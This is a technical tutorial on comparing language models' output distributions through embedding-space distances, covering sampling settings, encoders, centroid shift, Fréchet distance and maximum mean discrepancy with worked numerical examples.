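# Embedding-space distances between language model output distributions

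## Samples, embeddings and distances between models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and then want to know what changed. They can use a benchmark to learn whether the model got better or worse at tasks with a right answer, but they learn much less about its other behaviour, such as the tone and length of its answers, the advice it gives, and the subjects it writes about when the prompt doesn't specify one.

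Suppose someone gives a model the same 500 prompts before and after one round of fine-tuning and wants to know how much its answers changed. Reading all thousand answers would be slow, and two readers would probably disagree about the overall change. Embedding-space distances automate the comparison. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, turns each answer into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length), and a formula gives the distance between the set of 500 "before" vectors and the set of 500 "after" vectors.

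### The output distribution

A language model can produce different texts from the same prompt, because at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and the software around it draws one. Ideally, one would therefore compare a model's *output distribution* before and after training. This distribution is the probability of each possible text, given a fixed set of prompts and fixed sampling settings.

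The settings belong in the definition because they change the model's probabilities before the draw. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that the distribution over texts depends on both the underlying model and the decoding algorithm, the rule for picking tokens. Temperature is the most familiar setting. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature, exponentiates the results and rescales them to sum to 1. For three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at temperature 1, and 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at temperature 0.5.

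Truncation changes the probabilities again. Top-K sampling keeps only the K highest-scoring tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens in the example are enough (0.910). The third can no longer occur, and the other two rise to 0.731 and 0.269. The model's weights stay the same, but the texts would differ, and a distance between samples drawn with and without truncation would reflect that. A maximum length also affects the comparison, since a cap of 128 tokens may leave little more than the openings of long answers.

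Random seeds are easier to overlook. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that when a whole batch of requests shares one seed in vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models, every request receives the same random draws. Before any training, 6% to 9% of the texts that five models wrote under a shared seed opened with the same three words as another text in the batch, compared with at most 0.3% when each request had its own seed. Each text is still a fair draw from the model, but the usual statistics assume independent draws, and the texts in such a batch are not independent. The things to hold fixed are therefore prompts, temperature, truncation, maximum length and the rule for setting seeds.

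### Why the recipe goes through samples

Anyone with a language model's weights can calculate the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Calculating the whole output distribution this way is impractical because there are too many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^576 possible answers of 128 tokens.

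One way around this is to compare a smaller part of the output. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is an asymmetric measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) applies it only to the first token of the answer, using the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model scores highest. This takes little computation but ignores the rest of the answer. Someone who has both models can also estimate the divergence over whole texts by sampling from one model and computing the probability that each model assigns to the samples. But many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and human writing, a common standard of comparison, has none.

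Counting exact matches between samples does not work, because two samples of 500 long answers from the same model may have no text in common. The model would then appear completely different from itself. The comparison needs a measure of similarity that treats "keep it in the fridge" and "store it refrigerated" as almost the same answer, and embeddings provide one. In experiments by Pillutla and colleagues, estimates made without embeddings failed to reproduce the expected trends, such as the effects of model size and decoding, while the embeddings of most language models gave useful comparisons.

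All the methods in this family therefore share a recipe of three steps:

1. *Sample.* Draw texts x₁, …, xₙ from the first model and y₁, …, yₙ from the second, with the same prompts and settings.
2. *Embed.* Pass every text through one frozen embedding model g, which gives the vectors g(x₁), …, g(xₙ) and g(y₁), …, g(yₙ).
3. *Compare.* Compute a distance between the two sets of vectors.

The methods differ in the third step. Centroid shift compares the averages of the two sets of embeddings, and the Fréchet distance also compares their spread. Maximum mean discrepancy uses similarities between pairs of texts, while optimal transport measures how far the points in one set must move to match the other. MAUVE groups the embeddings into clusters and compares the two sets' histograms over those clusters.

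This method needs very little access to the model. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) lists only two requirements, the ability to sample from the model and the ability to embed the samples. The paper also states its assumption that distances between embeddings follow human judgements of similarity. This is a strong assumption, because the formula in the third step cannot recover information that the encoder discards in the second. Two models whose texts differ only in that information will have a distance of zero.

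### Inside an embedding model

An *embedding model*, or *encoder*, is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, called the text's *embedding*. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the steps. The network splits the text into tokens and computes a vector for each one, based on the token and those around it. A step called *pooling* then reduces these vectors to one. Mean pooling averages them. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector, because in a model that reads from left to right, only that vector can depend on the whole text. The encoders presented in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) use last-token pooling. They append an end-of-text marker and use its vector as the embedding, which has between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers depending on the size of the model.

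Suppose a text has three tokens with vectors (2, 5), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Mean pooling averages the vectors to give (3, 4), while last-token pooling keeps only the last one, (4, 4). Many encoders then *normalise* the result, dividing it by its length to keep only the direction. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8).

*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their entries. Two texts with embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and a *cosine distance* of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Whether 0.04 is a large distance depends on the encoder, since some encoders place all texts in a narrow cone and others spread them widely.

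Pooling has a cost for long answers. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, treat a text's embedding as the average of k sentence vectors of length 1 and derive an exact relation. If C is the mean cosine distance between pairs of sentences, the mean distance between the whole text and its own sentences is

1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k).

Two sentences with embeddings at right angles (k = 2, C = 1) give 0.29, so the text's embedding lies some way from both. Real encoders do not simply average sentences, but when Gao and colleagues joined ten sentences from scientific papers into one text and encoded it whole, the two quantities still rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88. If an encoder did average them, replacing one sentence in a ten-sentence answer would move the average by only a tenth of the change in that sentence's vector, even if the new sentence reversed the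 answer's advice.

The source of the token vectors matters even more. A language model's *hidden states* are token vectors that can be pooled directly, but training has shaped them to predict the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sentences, one about a merger and one about an operation, that both end with someone saying it was "done". Just before that last word, the model has much the same prediction to make in both, so its hidden states may be close together even though the sentences have little to do with each other. On 14 embedding tasks, pooled hidden states from two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters averaged about 33 points out of 100, while another set of internal vectors from the same models, with no extra training, averaged about 52.

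*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) measured how closely cosine similarity between sentence embeddings matched people's rankings of sentence pairs by similarity. Averaged outputs of BERT, the standard encoder at the time, reached a correlation of 54.8 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), below the 61.3 for averaged word vectors. After training on sentence pairs labeled for entailment and contradiction, the same network reached 74.9.

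In current encoders, this extra training is mostly *contrastive*. Each training example consists of a text, a second text that should lie near it, and others that should lie far away. *CardioEmbed* (2025), an encoder for cardiology, used a paraphrase by another language model as the near text and a sentence from a distant part of the corpus as the far one. Each similarity is divided by a small constant and exponentiated, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the near text's share of the total. With a constant of 0.1, a paraphrase at similarity 0.8 and an unrelated sentence at 0.3, that share is 0.993 and the loss is 0.007. If the unrelated sentence is also at 0.8, the share is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, and training pushes the two similarities apart.

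Training on paraphrases only partly achieves its goal of making an encoder ignore wording and keep meaning. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes converting Romanian language models into encoders with about 1.2 million paraphrase pairs, warns that a model can also lower its loss by picking up on shared vocabulary, names and local phrasing.

### Matched answers and pooled samples

With 500 answers before and 500 after, there are two ways to set them against each other. A *matched* comparison takes the old and the new answer to the same prompt, measures the distance between them and averages over prompts. A *pooled* comparison puts all the old answers in one heap and all the new ones in another, and forgets which prompt each came from. (The word is unlucky, since pooling tokens inside an encoder is a different operation.)

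The distance between two models' pooled answers can be zero even when the models answer every prompt differently. Suppose a model is asked whether raw carrots are safe to eat and whether raw kidney beans are. Before fine-tuning, it always correctly answers "Yes, that is safe" about the carrots and "No, that is not safe" about the beans. After a botched round of fine-tuning, it swaps the two answers, so both are wrong. The pooled answers are still half "yes" and half "no". If the encoder maps the two answers to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pools before and after fine-tuning contain the same two points in the same proportions, so every distance between the two distributions is zero. The matched cosine distance, which compares answers to the same prompt, is 1 on both prompts.

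Matched comparison also has a defect: it can give a nonzero distance even when a model has not changed. Suppose a model, asked to suggest a hobby, names chess half the time and gardening half the time. Two independent samples from this model will differ half the time. If the chess and gardening answers have cosine distance 1, the average matched distance is 0.5.

The solution is to draw several answers to each prompt from both models and compare the two sets prompt by prompt. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) formalizes this by treating a model as a random mapping from prompts to responses, so each prompt has its own response distribution. The pooled distribution averages these distributions over the prompts, which hides the swapped answers.

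A procedure can also compare pooled averages and still use the matching of answers by question. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a test of whether a service runs on a particular system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question). The tester asks each question several times under each of two system prompts and computes the cosine similarity between the mean embeddings of the two groups of answers. To judge the result, the tester shuffles answers between the groups, but only among answers to the same question, so that differences between questions cannot be mistaken for differences between system prompts.

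### Output embeddings and internal activations

Researchers also use the term "representation drift" for changes in a model's internal activations rather than its outputs. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far fine-tuning moves the average hidden state over a set of prompts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures the mean cosine distance between a model's internal vectors for the same held-out entities before and after training. This distance was about 11% under standard fine-tuning and about 5% under self-distillation, which uses the model's own predictions as training targets.

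Activation distances compare representations computed by the models themselves, so fine-tuning changes both the model being studied and the representation used to measure it. Reordering a network's hidden units, and the connecting weights to match, changes its activations but not the texts it writes. The output embeddings stay the same in that case because a separate, frozen encoder computes them from the text alone. Output embeddings can also be used to compare models whose weights are private. Activations can help identify which layers fine-tuning changed, but the distance between them does not measure how much the answers changed.

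### The reference point, and three questions

When a model is fine-tuned over several rounds, its distance from the previous round's model measures the latest change, and its distance from round 0, the model before the first round, measures the net change. The net change can be small even when the change in each round is large, because later rounds can reverse earlier ones.

Human text is the third option. When each prompt has an expected answer, the model's answer can be compared with it directly. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports such a comparison, in which the models' answers came closer to the expected answers after fine-tuning. Pillutla and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for open-ended writing, because many different continuations are equally good, so the two distributions have to be compared instead. Distance from human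 text also doesn't give the direction of the difference, so two models can be equally far from human text and still far from each other.

To interpret a reported distance, a reader needs to know whether it exceeds chance variation, what kind of change produced it, and whether another encoder would give a similar result. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight models on a shared pool of the models' own texts for five rounds, and the models' average embeddings moved a mean cosine distance of 0.083 from round 0. A repeat of the experiment with other seeds ended only about 0.0008 away from the first run, so chance does not explain the movement. Word counts suggested a change in style, with common function words such as "the" and "of" falling from 211 to 78 per thousand. The eight models moved together under two encoders, but they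 also grew much more alike under only one of them.

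## Centroid shift and the Fréchet distance

Liu and Han's figure of 0.083 for their eight retrained models is a cosine distance between average embeddings. The average of a set of embeddings is its *centroid*, and *centroid shift* is the length of the difference between two centroids:

shift = ‖ȳ − x̄‖,

where x̄ is the centroid of the first model's texts and ȳ that of the second's. Suppose each model wrote two texts. The first model's embeddings are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with centroid (0.8, 0.4). The second model's are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), with centroid (0.4, 0.8). The difference is (−0.4, 0.4), so the centroid shift is 0.566.

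The cosine distance between the same two centroids is 0.2. When both centroids have length r, the squared shift equals 2r² times the cosine distance. Here r² = 0.8, so the squared shift is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and the shift is 0.566. For a fixed r, halving the shift cuts the cosine distance to a quarter, so a small cosine distance can accompany a noticeable shift.

The cosine also ignores how long the centroids are, and with normalised embeddings that length carries information. Vectors of length 1 that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so a varied set of texts has a short centroid. The exact relation is

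‖centroid‖² = 1 − total variance,

where the total variance is the average squared distance of the embeddings from their centroid. Suppose half of a model's answers lie at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), and after fine-tuning every answer lies at (0.707, 0.707). The centroid goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.707, 0.707), a shift of 0.293. Its direction hasn't changed, so the cosine distance is zero.

### What the direction adds

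Two rounds of fine-tuning can each shift the centroid by 0.09, one because the answers became longer and the other because they became more flattering. The difference vectors ȳ − x̄ would probably point in different directions.

A direction in a space of a thousand dimensions means little by itself. One way to make it readable is to build an axis from texts whose difference is known. Someone interested in flattery could write neutral and flattering answers to the same questions, embed both sets, and subtract the neutral centroid from the flattering one. Suppose this gives the vector (0.3, 0, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Dividing by the length gives the unit axis u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). If fine-tuning moved the model's centroid by (0.06, 0.06, 0.03), a shift of 0.09, the part along the axis is

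0.06 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.06.

The model has moved 0.06 out of 0.5, or 12% of the way from neutral to flattering. It would have moved the same distance along this axis if 12% of its answers had switched from typically neutral to typically flattering. It has also moved 0.067 at right angles to the axis, and this change cannot be interpreted using the axis. The method also depends on the texts that define the axis. If the flattering examples are longer than the neutral ones, a model that has only become wordier will seem to have become more flattering.

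Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied both the size and direction of the changes language models make to people's essays. They used 86 first drafts about self-driving cars, written by university students in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. Abdulhai and colleagues had three language models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) revise the same drafts, embedded all the versions, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The models' arrows were longer than the students' and pointed in much the same direction, while the students' short arrows pointed in many directions. The models' arrows also ended in a region of the plot with no human essays.

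The centroid shift is the length of the average arrow, so arrows that point in opposite directions cancel. Four revisions that each move an essay by 0.1 give a centroid shift of 0.1 if they all move it to the right, but zero if one moves it up, one down, one left and one right. A centroid shift would therefore understate how much the students revised, but would capture most of the models' revisions. Dividing the centroid shift by the average length of the arrows gives a measure of their agreement in direction, which is 1 when they all point the same way.

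The sizes of the shifts need more careful interpretation. With the MiniLM encoder and the expert's comments in the prompt, the plots show shifts of 0.225 to 0.312 for "minimal" edits and 0.199 to 0.383 when the models expanded the essay. But the prompt for minimal edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which doesn't ask for small changes. Asking the models to revise for grammar is a better test of minimal editing. With a different encoder and no expert comments, this produced shifts of only 0.010 to 0.013. For two of the models, adding the comments raised the shift from 0.012 and 0.013 to 0.033 and 0.042, which is unsurprising, since the experts had commented on content as well as wording. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the movement in embedding space as a change in meaning, but some of it may be a change in style, because the models' general revisions also cut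 pronoun use by 40% to 60%.

These plots show only two dimensions, chosen by *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Projecting vectors onto a plane never lengthens a shift, but it can shorten some shifts more than others, so the smaller of two shifts can look larger. For example, if the plane keeps the first two of three coordinates, a shift of (0.3, 0, 0.4) has length 0.5 but appears as 0.3, while a shift of (0.35, 0, 0) appears at its full length of 0.35.

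*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses similar plots but measures a different quantity. It fine-tunes three models on mathematics problems with four methods and calculates how far each method moves the centroid of the model's hidden states, using one pooled vector per prompt. Like other activation distances, this one does not use sampled answers.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, dynamic fine-tuning, which weights the training signal by the probability of each token, often moved the centroid farthest. Yet of the four methods, it reduced average accuracy on tests outside mathematics the least, by 3.5 points compared with 6.2 for standard fine-tuning. When the score was instead the share of questions with at least one correct answer in four attempts, dynamic fine-tuning lowered it by 3.5 points and standard fine-tuning raised it by 0.6. The distance a centroid moves is therefore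 a poor indicator of how much ability a model has lost, even when the centroid comes from the model's own hidden states.

### Why the measured shift is too large

Two samples from the same model almost never have exactly the same centroid. The distance between centroids can't be negative, so these chance differences don't average out to zero over repeated experiments, and the measured shift tends to be too large.

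To calculate the size of this bias, let μ_P and μ_Q be the true centroids of the two models' output distributions, which one would get from unlimited samples. Let Σ_P and Σ_Q be the *covariance matrices*, which record how much each coordinate of the embeddings varies and how the coordinates vary together. The trace of a covariance matrix, tr(Σ), is the sum of the coordinates' variances, which equals the total variance.

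With n independent texts from the first model, the sample centroid is x̄ = μ_P + e_P, where e_P is a random error. In any one coordinate, averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n. Adding up the coordinates gives an expected squared error of tr(Σ_P)/n. In the same way, m texts from the second model give an error e_Q with expected squared length tr(Σ_Q)/m. The difference between the sample centroids is

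ȳ − x̄ = (μ_Q − μ_P) + e_Q − e_P.

Squaring its length produces the squares of the three parts, plus cross terms. The cross terms average zero, because the errors average zero and are independent of each other. What remains is

E‖ȳ − x̄‖² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr(Σ_P)/n + tr(Σ_Q)/m.

The last two terms are present even when the models are identical. If normalised embeddings have a total variance of 0.6, two randomly chosen texts have an average cosine similarity of 0.4. With 500 texts on each side, the two terms add up to 0.6/500 + 0.6/500 = 0.0024. The square root is 0.049, so two samples from the same model would typically show a centroid shift of about 0.049. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) shift for other cases with the same total variance.

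| Texts per side | No true shift | True shift 0.05 | True shift 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.155 | 0.163 | 0.253 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.206 |
| 5,000 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.201 |

With 50 texts, a true shift of 0.05 is almost impossible to distinguish from no shift. The bias in the estimated shift falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many texts. The bias also makes shifts from samples of different sizes hard to compare, because a small pilot will usually give a larger estimate than the full experiment.

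There is a simple correction. One can estimate the two variance terms from the samples and subtract them from the squared shift. The result is right on average, though it can be negative when the two centroids happen to lie unusually close together. (This corrected value is also the simplest case of maximum mean discrepancy.)

The calculation assumes that all the texts are independent draws, with the prompts also drawn at random. In practice both models usually answer the same prompts, which reduces the noise because differences between prompts affect both centroids equally. Suppose the total variance is 0.6, with 0.4 from differences between prompts and 0.2 from differences between answers to the same prompt. With one answer to each of 500 prompts, the typical shift between identical models is √(0.2/500 + 0.2/500) = 0.028. Shared random seeds can increase the noise by making texts within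 a sample resemble each other. Sampling one model twice is a safer way to estimate the noise than using the formula.

Projecting the centroid shift onto an axis chosen in advance avoids the bias, because the projection's errors can be positive or negative and average to zero. The projection is also less noisy, because only the variance along that axis matters. If this variance is 0.01, the standard error with 500 independent texts in each sample is √(0.01/500 + 0.01/500) = 0.006, and the movement of 0.06 toward flattery would be clear.

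### When the average stays in place

Even with a larger sample, the centroid shift can't detect a change that leaves the centroid where it was. For example, an encoder might map each answer to a single number for its stance on some proposal, with +1 for in favour, −1 for against and 0 for neutral. If a model's answers are split equally between +1 and −1 before fine-tuning and are always 0 afterwards, both centroids are 0. The centroid shift is therefore 0, even though no answer from the original model could have come from the fine-tuned one.

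Abdulhai and colleagues found a change of this general kind in an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. A language model classified the essays, and the proportion it labeled neutral was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a chatbot than among those without one. The experimenters assigned access to the chatbot at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who uses it heavily. The average stance doesn't change if equal numbers of essays for and against are replaced by neutral ones.

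Repeated training can have the same effect. Suppose a model answers −1, 0 or +1 with a single token, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its developers sample answers at temperature 0.5 and train the next model to reproduce them. Sampling at that temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the next model's are 0.167, 0.667 and 0.167. After a second round they are 0.056, 0.889 and 0.056. The variance falls from 0.5 to 0.33 and then to 0.11, but the centroid stays at 0, so anyone tracking only the centroid shift would miss the change.

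If the embeddings are normalised, an overall loss of variety must move the centroid, because a smaller total variance means a longer centroid. If the old answers lie at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and all the new ones at (1, 0), the centroid shifts by 0.2, though the cosine distance between the centroids is still zero. But the centroid can stay the same if variety moves from one direction to another without shrinking. If the old answers are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and the new ones are (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6), both centroids are (0.8, 0, 0). In this example, the old answers might vary in stance and the new ones only in tone.

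### Adding the spread

The *Fréchet distance* compares the spread of the embeddings as well as their average. It treats each set as if it came from a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution, which its mean and covariance describe completely) and calculates

F² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½).

The first term is the squared centroid shift. The second is zero when the covariance matrices are equal and positive otherwise. The exponent ½ means a matrix square root, the matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. In one dimension the formula reduces to

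F² = (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)²,

where σ is the standard deviation. Papers often report F² itself under the name Fréchet distance.

The Fréchet distance detects the change in the stance example that centroid shift misses. Both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 0, so F² = 0 + (1 − 0)² = 1. For the model trained on its own answers, F² from round 0 is 0.017 after one round and 0.14 after two. The Fréchet distance also separates the two models that vary in different directions. From one model to the other, the standard deviation goes from 0.6 to 0 along one axis and from 0 to 0.6 along another. When the covariance matrices are diagonal, the second term of F² is the sum of the squared differences in standard deviation along each axis, so here F² = 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.

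Estimating the covariance matrix requires far more text than estimating the centroid. In 1,024 dimensions, the centroid consists of 1,024 numbers, while the covariance matrix contains 524,800 distinct ones. A matrix estimated from 500 texts can show variation in at most 499 directions and has zero variance in the other 525. A second sample from the same model will miss different directions, and this mismatch adds to the Fréchet distance as if the two samples differed in spread.

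The noise remains substantial even with many more texts than dimensions. If the embeddings are Gaussian with equal variance in all d directions, sampling noise adds about (d + 1)/4 times as much to the covariance term of F² as to the squared centroid shift. For d = 1,024, this factor is about 256. If the total variance is 0.6 and each sample has 50,000 texts, two samples from the same model would typically have a centroid shift of 0.005 but a Fréchet distance of about 0.08. The problem is less severe for real embeddings, which usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions. Reducing the number of dimensions before computing the distance can also help, but it may discard the dimensions in which the models differ.

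The other limitation, which more text doesn't remove, is that two distributions can have the same mean and covariance but differ in other ways. Suppose a third model answers 0 three quarters of the time, +2 an eighth of the time and −2 an eighth of the time. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as for the model that always answers +1 or −1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. Yet the two models have no answers in common, since the third is usually neutral and occasionally extreme, while the other always takes a moderate side.

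### An early failure on long texts

The Fréchet distance came to text from image generation, where it is a standard measure. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) tested it on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 was given the first 35 tokens of each of 5,000 web texts, and its continuations were compared with the human ones at different maximum lengths, up to 1,024 tokens. The Fréchet distance from human text fell as the maximum length increased, but it should have grown for two reasons. Models of that generation tended to wander off the subject and become incoherent as they went on. Both versions also included the same human-written opening, which makes up a larger part of a short text and so should make short texts more similar.

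The assumption that embeddings are Gaussian may not be the cause. In their 2023 follow-up, Pillutla and colleagues again fitted Gaussians to the embeddings, but compared them with a score based on KL divergence. This score did get worse with length, as expected. However, they had first used PCA to reduce the embeddings from 1,024 dimensions to a handful, which could also explain the difference. Five or ten dimensions were enough to recover the expected trends, but performance dropped steeply at 100.

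Scale is another possible explanation. Multiplying every embedding by 0.5 halves the Fréchet distance but leaves the KL divergence unchanged, because the two sets are still just as easy to tell apart. If the embeddings of long texts bunch together, as averages over many tokens tend to do, the Fréchet distance can fall while the sets become easier to distinguish. Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional, and that for short texts the human and model means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1. For long texts, the means are 0.5 apart and both standard deviations are 0.2. The Fréchet distance falls from 1 to 0.5, but the gap between the means grows from 1 standard deviation to 2.5.

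Current models stay on topic for far more than 1,024 tokens, so the decline with length that the Fréchet distance missed in GPT-2's text may no longer exist, but the problem of scale would remain. If a model's answers grow longer over several rounds of fine-tuning while their Fréchet distance from human text falls, the fall alone is poor evidence that the model's writing has become more like human writing.

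## Maximum mean discrepancy and optimal transport

One of the earlier stance models answers +1 or −1 with equal probability, and another mostly answers 0 and sometimes ±2. The Fréchet distance between them is zero because they have the same mean and variance. Comparing a third property, such as the average fourth power, would distinguish these two models, but other pairs would match on all three. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can compare infinitely many properties at once. It uses a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two texts or vectors.

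A similarity function only counts as a kernel if it is an inner product in disguise. There must be some list of features φ(x) for which k(x, y) is the sum of the products of the entries of φ(x) and φ(y). On single numbers, for instance, k(x, y) = xy + x²y² is a kernel, and its features are x and x². MMD is the distance between the two models' average features, and its square is

MMD² = ‖E φ(x) − E φ(y)‖² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y),

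where x and x′ are independent texts from the first model, y and y′ are independent texts from the second, and E is the average. Multiplying out the square gives the right-hand side, which no longer contains φ. One needs only the average similarity within each model's texts and the average similarity between them, so the list of features can be infinitely long. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed this distance into a set of statistical tests.

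The simplest choice is the linear kernel, k(x, y) = x·y. The average of x·x′ over independent texts from P is ‖μ_P‖², so the formula becomes ‖μ_P‖² + ‖μ_Q‖² − 2μ_P·μ_Q, which is the squared centroid shift. The kernel with features x and x² also detects changes in variance. It gives MMD² = 1 between the model that answers ±1 and one that always answers 0. But it still gives zero for the earlier pair whose Fréchet distance was zero, since the averages of x and x² are the same for both.

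The *Gaussian kernel* has no such limit:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

Identical embeddings have similarity 1, and similarity falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width σ, or *bandwidth*. Take σ = 1 and compare the ±1 model with the one that always answers 0. Two answers from the first model agree half the time, with similarity 1, and otherwise lie 2 apart, with similarity e⁻² = 0.135. Their average similarity is 0.568. Two answers from the second model always have similarity 1. An answer from each lies 1 apart, with similarity e^(−½) = 0.607. So

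MMD² = 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.355,

where the centroid shift was zero. For the pair that the Fréchet distance could not separate, the same calculation gives 0.148.

Gretton and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Two distributions are equal exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. MMD is named for what it measures, the largest difference in averages over a particular family of smooth functions. With a Gaussian kernel, this family can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely on a bounded region, and embeddings of length 1 lie in such a region. The guarantee applies to the distributions of embeddings, not to the distributions of texts.

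Gretton and colleagues call the function with the largest difference the witness function. Up to a constant, its value at a point t is E k(x, t) − E k(y, t), the average similarity of t to the first model's texts minus its average similarity to the second's. Someone who has found a large MMD can sort all the answers by this value and read the two ends of the list, which hold the answers most typical of one model relative to the other.

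### Estimating MMD from samples

With n texts x₁, …, xₙ from one model and m texts y₁, …, yₘ from the other, the unbiased estimator is

MMD²ᵤ = (1/(n(n−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(m(m−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums leave out the similarity of each text to itself. With a Gaussian kernel that similarity is always 1, so including it would overstate how similar the texts within each sample are. The same bias inflates the centroid shift. With a linear kernel, the estimator equals the squared centroid shift minus the two estimated variance terms.

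An estimator that is right on average when the true value is zero must sometimes be negative. Suppose we draw two answers from the ±1 model, then two more from the same model. One time in four, both samples contain a +1 and a −1. The similarity within each sample is then 0.135, while the average similarity between the samples is 0.568, because half of those pairs match exactly. The estimate is 0.135 + 0.135 − 2 × 0.568 = −0.86. One time in eight, one sample is all +1 and the other all −1, and the estimate is 1.73. In every other case it is 0. The average is (−0.86)/4 + 1.73/8 = 0, which is the true value. Including the self-similarities would raise the average to 0.43.

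A negative estimate means that any difference is too small to detect with this sample. Setting the estimate to zero would bring back part of the bias.

Computing the maximum mean discrepancy requires comparing every text with every other, so doubling the number of texts quadruples the work. With 500 texts from each distribution, a laptop can easily compute the roughly half a million similarities. Gretton and colleagues also give a version that uses each text only once. It needs more texts for the same reliability, but suits cases where text is plentiful and computing time is limited.

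### Choosing the bandwidth

A Gaussian kernel can detect any difference between two distributions of embeddings if the samples are large enough. How large depends heavily on σ.

If σ is much greater than the distances between texts, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ², and MMD² is close to the squared centroid shift divided by σ². The kernel is then almost insensitive to anything other than the average. At σ = 1, a move from "always 0" to "always 1" gives an MMD² of 0.787, about twice the 0.355 for the change from ±1 to 0. At σ = 10, the two values are 0.00998 and 0.00007, so the MMD² for the change that moves the average is 134 times as large.

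If σ is too small, every text resembles only itself. For normalised embeddings with a total variance of 0.6, the average squared distance between two texts is 1.2. With σ = 0.1, a pair at that distance has a similarity of e⁻⁶⁰, which is effectively zero. All three averages in the formula are then close to zero, whether or not the models differ, and the comparison reduces to counting exact matches.

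The usual compromise is the *median rule*, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of texts in the pooled samples. A pair at the median distance then has a similarity of 0.61. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that this makes σ² roughly twice the total variance, about 1.2 in the example, and calls the rule a reasonable default.

The rule works less well when most of the distance between texts is unrelated to the change. Suppose answers to different prompts lie about 10 apart, while the change from ±1 to 0 happens within each prompt. Nearly all pairs involve two different prompts, so the median is about 10, and MMD² falls below 0.0001. Comparing only answers to the same prompt, with a bandwidth chosen from those pairs, brings MMD² back to 0.355. The median also depends on the samples, so applying the rule separately to each comparison can change the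 bandwidth, and MMD values are comparable only if they use the same bandwidth.

### Many dimensions, and kernels that learn

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) show that the power of kernel tests falls polynomially with the number of dimensions when the difference between the distributions stays comparable. Researchers had believed for some time that these tests kept their power in high dimensions, which the paper attributes partly to confusing accurate estimation of MMD with deciding whether it is zero.

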